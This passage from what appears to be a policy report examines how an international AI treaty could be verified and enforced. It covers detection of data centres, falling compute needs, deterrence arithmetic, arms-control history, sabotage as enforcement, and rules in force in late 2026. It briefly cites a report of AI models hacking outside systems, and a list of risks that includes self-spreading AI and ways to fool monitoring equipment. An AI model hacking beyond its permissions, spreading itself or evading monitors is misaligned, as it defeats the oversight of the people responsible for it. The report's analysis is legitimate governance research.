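| Security features in the chips | States may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing | Some features are common, but verification needs more research |
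| Network taps | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs more research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Analysis probably needs separate computers that both sides trust | Needs more research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Ready to use |
| Interviews with staff | People may lie successfully | Usable with little preparation |
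| National intelligence | Other countries may be unable to check the findings | Already in use |

Several imperfect methods can work well together if they fail for different reasons. If a power meter and a whistleblower programme each missed 30 percent of violations at a data centre, and their failures were independent, only 9 percent of violations would escape both. But a small, loyal staff might defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, so adding interviews could help less than it would if the failures were independent. Extra equipment at known data centres also does not help find hidden ones.

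The six layers are also meant for large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of AI chips running for several months. At the training speed used above, even 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, four times the draft treaty's limit. So even if the layers reliably detect large projects, they may miss smaller ones that violate the treaty.

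Most of the methods that governments could use immediately are the ones whose success is hardest to predict. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology, but nobody knows in advance whether anyone will come forward. Technical checks could be more conclusive, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could evade them until researchers make substantial progress. Kimpson's experiment is a step in that direction because it shows that a sensor outside the chip can detect training even when someone tries to disguise it. The remaining work includes making the equipment hard to tamper with, testing it against determined opponents and installing it across whole data centres.

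Some of the infrastructure needed to detect violations doesn't exist yet. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* would require special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they could analyse evidence without exposing secrets. Research on these problems is growing. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss sensors, repeated computation, cryptographic proofs and related methods.

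In a study of possible cooperation between the United States and China for the Safe AI Forum, Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and expect that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and companies.

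Each country would also have to know that the other's inspections were genuine. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments carry out the necessary checks and do not examine how the United States and China would verify each other's work. If Chinese inspectors approved a Chinese data centre, American officials would need their own access or some other evidence they trusted. Intelligence agencies might provide such evidence, but a government that learned of a violation from a spy might be unable to show it to anyone without exposing the spy.

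## How long detection keeps working as AI gets cheaper to build

Satellites can find most data centres above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that is enough only while a dangerous system needs at least that many chips. The number needed falls as better algorithms and training data deliver the same capability with less computation. Computation is also getting cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades.

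A fixed rule therefore restrains developers less each year. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, developers could match Grok 4 in less than six years without exceeding the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If it falls by 90% each year, it would take them less than three years.

*Is a pause enforceable?*, a post about Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, suggests that every policy may have a facility size or compute threshold below which it can no longer be enforced. How soon dangerous systems can be built below that threshold depends mainly on how fast the computation they need is falling.

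### How fast the requirement falls

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Most later estimates for training are higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls sixfold each year. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They measured how much capability rose with extra computation within families of models that a company had trained by the same method, then calculated how much extra computation would have produced a year's improvement without better methods. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, and the uncertainty ranged from no yearly fall to a fiftyfold one.

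Another approach tracks the least computation that any model has needed to reach a given score. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from Scher and colleagues' institute, MIRI, uses this approach and finds that the minimum fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. It forecasts a fall of about 20-fold in the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of these studies, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

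The newest estimate is lower, at about 2.5-fold, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli (2026) calculated it in October by pooling four sources in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. But the main source measured the computation needed to run a finished model, not to train one, so the result does little to confirm the threefold figure for training. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate is more relevant. If it is right, rules on training will fail in about half the time that Scher and colleagues' figure implies.

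Better algorithms might help a hidden project less than these estimates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer's advantage over an older design was about 6-fold in runs of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26-fold in runs 30 times larger. If better algorithms help large runs most, a limit that keeps runs small would also slow progress. However, the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, a millionth of the draft treaty's limit, so the pattern may not hold for runs near that limit.

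Epoch AI also thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better data. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that, with data and model size held constant, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls only about 1.6-fold a year. One source of better data is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the computation. But distillation does not by itself produce abilities that the larger model lacks. If an agreement stopped everyone from training more capable models, a hidden project would have no such model to copy.

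### How many years that leaves

Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, running for three months. If the number needed falls threefold each year, 10,000 will be enough in about 2.1 years, which is the logarithm of 10 (the ratio between the two numbers) divided by the logarithm of 3. The table repeats the calculation for smaller facilities and other rates. The 1.5-fold row covers the case where limits on research have slowed progress, though nobody has measured how much they would slow it.

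| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until 10,000 H100-equivalents are enough | 1,000 | 100 | 16 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 11.4 | 17.0 | 21.6 | 28.4 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

The starting figure is an assumption, since nobody knows how many chips a dangerous system would need. If the true number is a million, every entry in the threefold row grows by 2.1 years. If it is 10,000, satellites are already at the limit of what they can detect.

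The calculation also assumes that violators learn of every improvement, that detection gets no better and that the training run always lasts three months. A violator willing to train for a year could do the same work with 25,000 chips, and if the computing needed falls threefold each year, that number would drop to 10,000 within ten months. Newer chips could also help a violator. Satellite detection relies on spotting cooling equipment, so chips that do more computing for the same heat would add computing power without making a site look any bigger. Successful tracking of new chips would prevent this.

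Progress may also speed up. Tadepalli models a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems. For the loop to sustain itself without more chips or staff, AI has to take over research tasks quickly enough, and the amount of research it can do with each chip has to grow quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability that the loop will sustain itself, because the data are too poor to estimate one. If it did, progress could be faster than even the tenfold row shows.

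### Less time to respond

Growth in computing power can undermine an agreement even if nobody improves an algorithm. In Gan's worked example, a country needs 12 months to catch up with a rival that has paused. If both sides keep adding chips during the pause, a secret project that starts a year later needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. The gap between the two countries' AI systems is the same after two years, but the leader has less than half the original time to discover the project and respond.

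Gan then works out how much monitoring the two countries would be willing to pay for. Each values cooperation at 2.5, a successful secret breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If a country is caught cheating in time, the result is an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as cooperating. As the time available to catch a breakout shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster to keep the chance that high, which costs more.

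After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. Halving its cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures come from invented values, so they don't predict how long a real agreement would last, but they show why Plan A's five-year pause might need monitoring that gets cheaper or better over time. In Gan's model, the time to respond would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing.

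### What could end governments' ability to restrain AI

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett, a co-author of the draft treaty, presented the paper at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
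| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new approaches to AI, including inference scaling; the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of AI systems that can survive and spread without human help |
| Difficult | Chips that governments cannot trace; chip production that they cannot track; distributed training; failure of limits on research; dependence on AI; changes in the balance of power between countries |
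| Reversible | Ways to fool monitoring equipment; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept inspections; lack of credible punishment |

Barnett does not predict which of these will come first, and says that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. Some of these developments are already happening, as algorithms improve, companies publish research on distributed training, and chips spread through legal sales and smuggling. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which US prosecutors charged the co-founder of a technology company with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. That sum would buy about 80,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give.

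Detection could stop working more suddenly if someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training creates many copies. One government could not prove to another that it had deleted them all. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors may have to watch anyone with a handful of chips instead of concentrating on large data centres.

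Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can greatly speed up AI research, even if it can't cause a disaster itself. Such a model could find better algorithms while running on chips that inspectors had approved for ordinary use. Developers also have strong reasons to build it, and it may be less obviously dangerous than a model that can design weapons.

### Why restrict research, and how to check

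The case for restricting research is that it would slow the yearly fall. Comparing the rows of the first table, slowing it from threefold to 1.5-fold would keep satellites useful for another 3.6 years and delay by more than 13 years the point at which 16 chips are enough. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Research is harder for inspectors to see than chips are, as Carlsmith points out, and researchers can carry ideas across borders. Barnett considers keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly, but some could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments would also struggle to prove that they had no classified research programmes, because inspectors would need access to secret sites, which even an honest government might refuse.

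Few people can do the research that makes AI cheaper to build, so enforcement is easier. A government that recruited many of the best researchers into a secret project would have to explain their disappearance. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. Limits on computation would therefore slow research as well as training.

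Both advantages could disappear. If AI systems can do the research, interviews with humans will reveal much less. And if better data drives much of the progress, a ban on algorithm research would not stop that part of it. Governments would then have to restrict work on training data too, which is a large industry. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion in August 2025, according to Epoch AI. These restrictions would be much broader than the narrow ones Scher and colleagues hope for.

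### Linked clusters and home computers

Distributed training splits one training run across chips in different places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two forms, one in which large companies link their own data centres and another in which communities pool their computers over the internet. Either could let a developer use many chips without putting them all in one easily visible building.

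The draft treaty would leave 16-chip clusters unmonitored. Sixty of them, costing about $30 million in total, could together reach the treaty's training limit in about a month if linking them wasted no time. Connections between clusters are slower than those inside a data centre, so the run would take longer. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could arrange their hardware this way to avoid registration.

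Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that decentralized training could work at the scale of leading models, but that the groups using it are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. Their training runs have grown about 20-fold a year, while the largest runs overall have grown about 5-fold a year (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). In July 2026, the largest runs were still a thousand times larger. If both trends continued, closing that gap would take about five years. If an agreement stopped the largest runs from growing, it would take a little over two, although the groups would then be working illegally and might find it harder to recruit people or buy chips.

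Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters. Many distributed training methods keep a full copy of the model at each site, so this would restrict how large a model those clusters could train together. Governments could also lower the number of chips people may keep, ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or give the search to intelligence agencies. The memory limit is probably the least intrusive option because it applies to equipment rather than to people's communications.

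Barnett's extreme case is a dangerous model that someone could train on a single consumer graphics card. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be morally wrong to try. If the compute needed to train such a model fell threefold each year, one H100-equivalent would be enough after 10.5 years, which is still more powerful than a gaming card. But a ten-year extrapolation is very uncertain, and efficiency gains measured in large training runs may never make the same training possible on a single card.

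### Accepting failure or watching more people

As dangerous systems need fewer chips, enforcers must either miss more violations or watch more places. While such a system needs 10,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors can focus on large data centres. If it needs only 100, they have to search among millions of ordinary businesses. In the threefold case, the requirement falls to 100 in a little over six years. Keeping the same level of protection would then require far greater powers than governments originally requested.

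How long a rule lasts affects the danger from its enforcers. Alexander's comparison between chip rules and prescription drugs may be fair when the rules begin but become less fair every year. Critics such as Howard therefore have a stronger case against an agreement meant to last decades than against a three-year one. Supporters can respond by setting a breaking point in advance and promising not to enforce the rule below it. After that, they would have to rely on resilience, which Scher and colleagues consider inadequate.

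Limits on research would put AI researchers under closer scrutiny but give governments less reason to search small businesses and homes. If the limits slowed the yearly fall from threefold to 1.5-fold, the 100-chip problem would arrive after 17 years instead of 6. Someone worried about mass surveillance could therefore reasonably support them. But researchers would lose some freedom immediately, while the benefit to everyone else would depend on an uncertain forecast and on the limits working.

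### Whether to act early

Barnett argues that governments should act while chips are still concentrated and before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. They could trace existing chips, require new ones to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent computing power, and stop chipmaking equipment from spreading to countries unlikely to accept inspections. Developers would report what their models can do and how many chips they hold. These measures would allow AI development to continue, but enforcing a later halt would take fewer searches.

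The main objection to early action is that it rests on weaker evidence. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how much hardware can spread before control becomes impossible, or how to turn test results into a reliable measure of danger. Governments might burden people to prevent a threat that turns out to be small or distant. Some of these measures would also affect the balance of power. Encouraging small buyers to rent, for example, would make them more dependent on a few large cloud companies. Even discussing a future ban could lead governments to stockpile chips in secret.

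Waiting for better evidence could do very little harm or use up most of the time available. At the slow end of Epoch AI's range, a system that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need 10,000 in about 3.3 years. At the fast end, that drop would take seven months. That uncertainty is a good reason to begin with measures that governments can undo, such as a register of chips, and to demand stronger evidence before banning research. A government can abolish a register more easily than it can recover chips that have disappeared, but officials who find the register useful for other purposes may not want to give it up.

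## Whether detected violations would be stopped or punished

A state thinking of cheating with a secret AI project will try to predict how other governments would respond if they discovered it. If the state expects months of argument followed by mild sanctions, even excellent inspectors may not deter it.

### When cheating pays

A simple calculation shows how detection and response work together. Let d be the chance that others detect a violation, and s the chance that, having detected it, they stop it in time. A violator that gets away with it gains G. If others stop the violator, it gains nothing and pays a penalty L. The expected value of cheating is then (1 − d × s) × G − d × s × L. Cheating does not pay when this is below zero, which means:

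d × s > G / (G + L)

Suppose inspectors detect 90 percent of violations and governments stop half of those in time. The chance that a violation is both detected and stopped is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent. If the penalty is as large as the gain from cheating, the break-even chance is 50 percent, so a violator can still expect to gain. Perfect detection would only raise the chance to that break-even point. With detection still at 90 percent, stopping 60 percent of detected violations instead of 50 would raise it to 54 percent.

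| Gain compared with penalty | Share of violations that others must detect and stop | Chance of response needed if inspectors detect 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | More than 33 percent | More than 37 percent |
| Equal | More than 50 percent | More than 56 percent |
| 3 times as large | More than 75 percent | More than 83 percent |
| 9 times as large | More than 90 percent | Even a certain response only breaks even |
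| 99 times as large | More than 99 percent | No response is enough |

Gan's figure of 32 percent comes from the same formula, with a gain of 0.7 and a penalty of 1.5.

A decisive lead in AI would belong near the bottom of the table. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a country that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. A government that believed this would consider a trade sanction minor by comparison. Negotiators can reduce the temptation to cheat by choosing a rule that offers less to gain from breaking it. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating would change the balance of power less. This is one argument for keeping several AI developers close in capability, as Plan A tries to do.

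The formula assumes that a response takes away the gain. If the violator has already trained its model and hidden copies, it keeps G despite the penalty, L. Deterrence then requires d × s × L to exceed G, which is impossible if the gain is larger than the penalty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) therefore calls for continuous checks during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and consequences agreed in advance. The consequences could begin with closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets.

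Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also favours deciding early how to respond. Wagman, who once headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks perfect verification is impossible and that cheating only has to be detectable and damaging enough to the cheater to make compliance rational. Governments would agree on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI, and on which work must slow or stop when those signs appear. This would leave less to debate in a crisis, though the two sides could still disagree about whether one had appeared.

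### What happened when states broke arms-control rules

North Korea continued its nuclear programme long after inspectors found a violation. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the country's plutonium did not match its declaration. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites, and the agency reported the country to the UN Security Council in 1993. The council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. The United States considered bombing the main nuclear site, but this could have started a war that devastated South Korea.

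The two countries instead made a deal in 1994 that froze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, until the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and North Korea expelled the inspectors. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed broad sanctions five days later. The response had delayed the programme without stopping it. Fourteen years passed between the discovery and the test, whereas an AI developer with enough chips could finish a forbidden training run in days or months.

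Iraq was a more encouraging case, at least for a time. According to Coe and Vaynman, the country came very close to building nuclear weapons before the Gulf War of 1991. After its defeat, inspections, sanctions and limited military strikes kept Iraq under pressure, and it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. But it planned to restart them once the sanctions ended. Inspectors also missed parts of the nuclear programme and most of the biological one until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

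Outsiders also could not see the success. US intelligence agencies still concluded in 2002 that Iraq was pursuing banned weapons, largely because Iraq had previously hidden them so well that a lack of evidence reassured no one. Iraq accepted inspections only after losing a war, and nobody could put the United States or China under comparable pressure.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Daley attributes this partly to the technology, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Soviet Union, one of those five, helped found the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk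 in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced suspicions the next year, but Russia did not acknowledge the programme until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Three cases are too few to estimate s, but they show that it depends heavily on who the violator is and how much others would lose by responding. An AI agreement would have to restrain the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and vetoes in the Security Council.

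### When reassurance exposes a state to attack

Stricter inspections can give the inspected state a reason to refuse them. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model in which one state may secretly arm and another may monitor it. The monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but reveal so little that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. Inspectors might, for example, find targets for an air strike or recruit people for a coup. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

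In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, even if states responded slowly and were strongly tempted to cheat. A state that cheated under perfect monitoring would do no better than in an open arms race, because its rival would know immediately and respond as it would have without a deal. Both would therefore prefer the agreement, which saves them the cost of the race. On this view, protecting other secrets during inspections could matter as much as threatening harsher punishment.

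How much an inspection exposes depends on what it has to cover. Checking a ban on producing nuclear material requires visits to a few large plants, but checking a ban on making that material into weapons might require searches of many military bases, where inspectors would also see much that is unrelated to the ban. Rules on training in large data centres resemble the ban on production, while rules on AI research are more like the ban on weapons-making. Most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could count without inspections. The superpowers agreed to inspections in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles only after they came to see the risk of exposure as mild.

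Daley applies this history to a US-Chinese agreement to declare all training runs above a set size, and gives three warnings:

- **Evidence of compliance comes mixed with secrets.** Records that confirm the size of a training run may also show how fast a country can mobilise its chips, or which data centres do military work.
- **Better monitoring can mean better spying.** AI tools that find forbidden runs can also combine harmless-looking records with satellite images and job advertisements to work out a developer's plans. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the same point about new technology in arms control generally.
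- **Politicians decide how much doubt is acceptable.** In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Experts could estimate the chance of missing a test, but they could not say what chance a government should accept.

These problems reinforce each other. A state that fears spying withholds data, which leaves its rival less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. Daley suggests designing each check so that the inspected state can confirm what inspectors collected and kept. Daley also suggests having independent experts test how easy the checks are to evade, so that opponents could not present every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw. Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it.

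All this assumes that both countries want an agreement. Daley notes that a leader expecting a lasting advantage has little reason to give its rival any warning. President Trump expressed a similar view in September 2026, after the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. He said he had not wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

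### Sanctions, export controls and halted chips

Sanctions are the usual punishment for breaking a treaty. They can impose large costs on a weak economy, but they work slowly and leave the violator's data centres running. The United States or China could veto any Security Council sanctions against itself. Other governments could impose their own sanctions, but they would lose trade with one of the world's two largest economies.

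Export controls limit AI more directly, because a country that cannot buy chips will find it harder to add computing power, though it keeps the chips it already has. China could retaliate by limiting exports of rare earths, as it did in 2025 to gain leverage over the United States and its allies. It refines most of the world's supply, which chipmakers and many other industries need. A country already under strict controls also has less to lose by cheating. The United States could give China more reason to comply by selling it some chips and threatening to stop, though the sales would help China catch up.

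Violations of these controls can also continue for some time before anyone responds. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in December 2026 at which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion. Lawmakers planned further hearings and were considering subpoenas. These steps may deter other sellers, but they cannot undo computation the chips have already performed.

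Plan A's halt switches would be much faster, and could stop a training run before it finished. But a hidden data centre full of older chips would have no switches. A government might avoid using the switches frivolously for fear of losing its own AI services in retaliation, but the same fear could make it hesitate over a real violation. How to share control of the switches is a separate design problem.

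### Sabotage as enforcement

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on states' existing ability to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Any state that made a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to disable the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this situation, whether or not they sign a treaty.

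A state would escalate its attacks in steps, starting with spying on developers' messages and devices. It could then secretly corrupt a rival's training data or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres' cooling systems or nearby power plants, and after that bomb the data centres. The most severe step would be to attack many data centres at once or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

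They also think defending data centres would be impractical. No above-ground data centre can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

The threat of sabotage is more credible than a promise of international sanctions, because a state that believes its survival is at stake doesn't need anyone's permission to act. This raises s in the formula, but sabotage may do little to raise L. If the violator loses only the time and money it spent on one training run, the penalty is small compared with a decisive lead, so saboteurs have to succeed almost every time. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. Sabotage also requires a known target, so it works best against the large data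 centres that inspectors could find anyway.

Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so an attacker can disguise sabotage as an ordinary failure. But a government that doesn't realise it has been punished may try again. Hendrycks and colleagues want every state's readiness to attack to be common knowledge. That would help with deterrence, but it would require governments to be open about operations they prefer to deny.

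Open attacks could start a war, because a government whose power plants suddenly failed might not know whether its rival wanted to stop one training run or was preparing an invasion. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states explain the escalation ladder beforehand and build large data centres far from cities. States would also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody attacked a facility that only ran consumer services. Joint off-switches could eventually replace some attacks. These measures would make mistakes less likely, but a rival could still attack on suspicion alone, so a country could lose its data centres even if it kept every agreed rule.

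### Punishing cheats more than they gain

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that people publicly agree to make the penalty for breaking an AI agreement larger than the violator's gain. Under the formula, this keeps the required chance of punishment below half, however large the gain. If the penalty were always twice the gain, others would have to detect and stop only a third of violations. The combination of 90 percent detection and 50 percent response, which failed earlier, would then be enough.

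No government could easily impose a penalty twice as large as lasting military dominance, so Manheim leaves the punishment to the future superintelligence. If the system shared human values, it would understand that treachery was wrong. It would also probably have learned about the public agreement from its training data, and it might punish its creators or refuse to reward them. A government considering a secret project would have to worry that it would gain nothing even if it succeeded.

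This would take almost no resources to try, but whether it deters a violator depends on what the violator believes. A leader who expected to build a system completely loyal to them would not fear its judgment. Manheim replies that even its creators could not trust a system with no respect for widely shared commitments. That is a good reason not to build one, but a reckless leader may not accept it. The punishment would also come only after someone had taken the risk that the agreement was meant to prevent. Manheim expects the idea to shift incentives slightly and support other rules, not replace them.

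### The rules in December 2026

Few of the current rules and proposals for advanced AI combine a clear duty with a sanction that somebody can already impose.

| Rule or proposal | Who could act | Sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Company boards, after reports from auditors | None named | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | US Commerce Secretary; third parties harmed by a model | Blocked releases, emergency halts, liability | Discussion draft |
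| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Refusal to approve a release | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department; Attorney General | Blocked models; daily fines in the July version | Proposed, since revised |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, for general-purpose models | Fines; restriction or withdrawal of a model | In force, with some duties postponed |
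| Paris Call | The signatories themselves | None named | Signed 9 November 2026 |
| UN framework | Nobody yet | None yet | Called for on 23 November 2026 |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump, promising to monitor their models, hire outside auditors and have a board committee at each company review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

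The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors and set up internal monitoring teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A missed deadline would be easy to see, but the response would depend on the company's own board or on public pressure. Internal warnings do not always lead to action. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

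The US government has more power over these companies than the accord suggests. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump already decides when companies may release powerful models, and on what terms, without explicit authority from Congress. This could let the government respond quickly to a dangerous model. But the White House has not published its standards, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is blocking a model for safety reasons or to punish a company it dislikes.

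The three proposals in Congress would put such powers into law. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a project almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

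Fines have to be large to matter to these companies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). One violation lasting a year would cost up to $365 million, about 0.03 percent of the $1.4 trillion valuation that Basu reports OpenAI was seeking in September. A company might accept such a fine to keep its lead, but it could not satisfy an order to stop by paying.

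Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can impose larger fines on developers of general-purpose models, up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that would be up to $1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand information and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. These powers took effect in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. Even when fully in force, the Act applies only to companies that do business in Europe, and it cannot stop a foreign government's secret project.

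International commitments are weaker still. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, promising to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent inspectors could make it harder for a government to dismiss evidence of a violation as a rival's propaganda. But unless the framework also gave someone the power to respond, any response would depend on the same governments that had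 to decide what to do about North Korea.

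## How monitoring and control powers have been used

Critics of enforcement predict function creep, the use of a power for purposes beyond its original one. Governments have monitored people, inspected facilities and restricted technology for decades, so their record partly tests that prediction. That record includes serious abuses, powers that stayed close to their original purpose, and one set of controls that the US government largely gave up.

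### FBI searches of foreign intelligence data

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. A special court reviews the agencies' procedures every year. The agencies may not target Americans, but they collect Americans' messages whenever a target is in contact with one. The FBI receives data on about 3 percent of the targets and may search it for an American's name or email address. Such a search must have a proper purpose, be based on specific facts and avoid retrieving unrelated information.

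For several years the Justice Department's lawyers found no significant problems with the FBI's searches of Section 702 data, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). Around 2016 they began to find many more improper searches. Some FBI staff misunderstood the legal standard, and a tool that ran searches in batches could turn one bad decision into many violations. The FBI's software also included Section 702 data in searches by default, because its designers didn't want staff to miss a threat. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as staff were applying them, violated the law and the Constitution.

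The violations continued. The department's reports of violations in 2020 and 2021 included searches for people arrested during the summer 2020 protests, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The department also told the court that the FBI had not searched for any American solely to find evidence of a crime during a three-month period, a claim the court said "strains credulity".

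The inspector general's account points mostly to misunderstanding and badly designed software, not a plan to suppress dissent. But FBI staff still used Section 702 to look up protesters and campaign donors, even though the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, had argued in 2014 that it would be a poor tool for political surveillance because it forbids comprehensive monitoring of any American.

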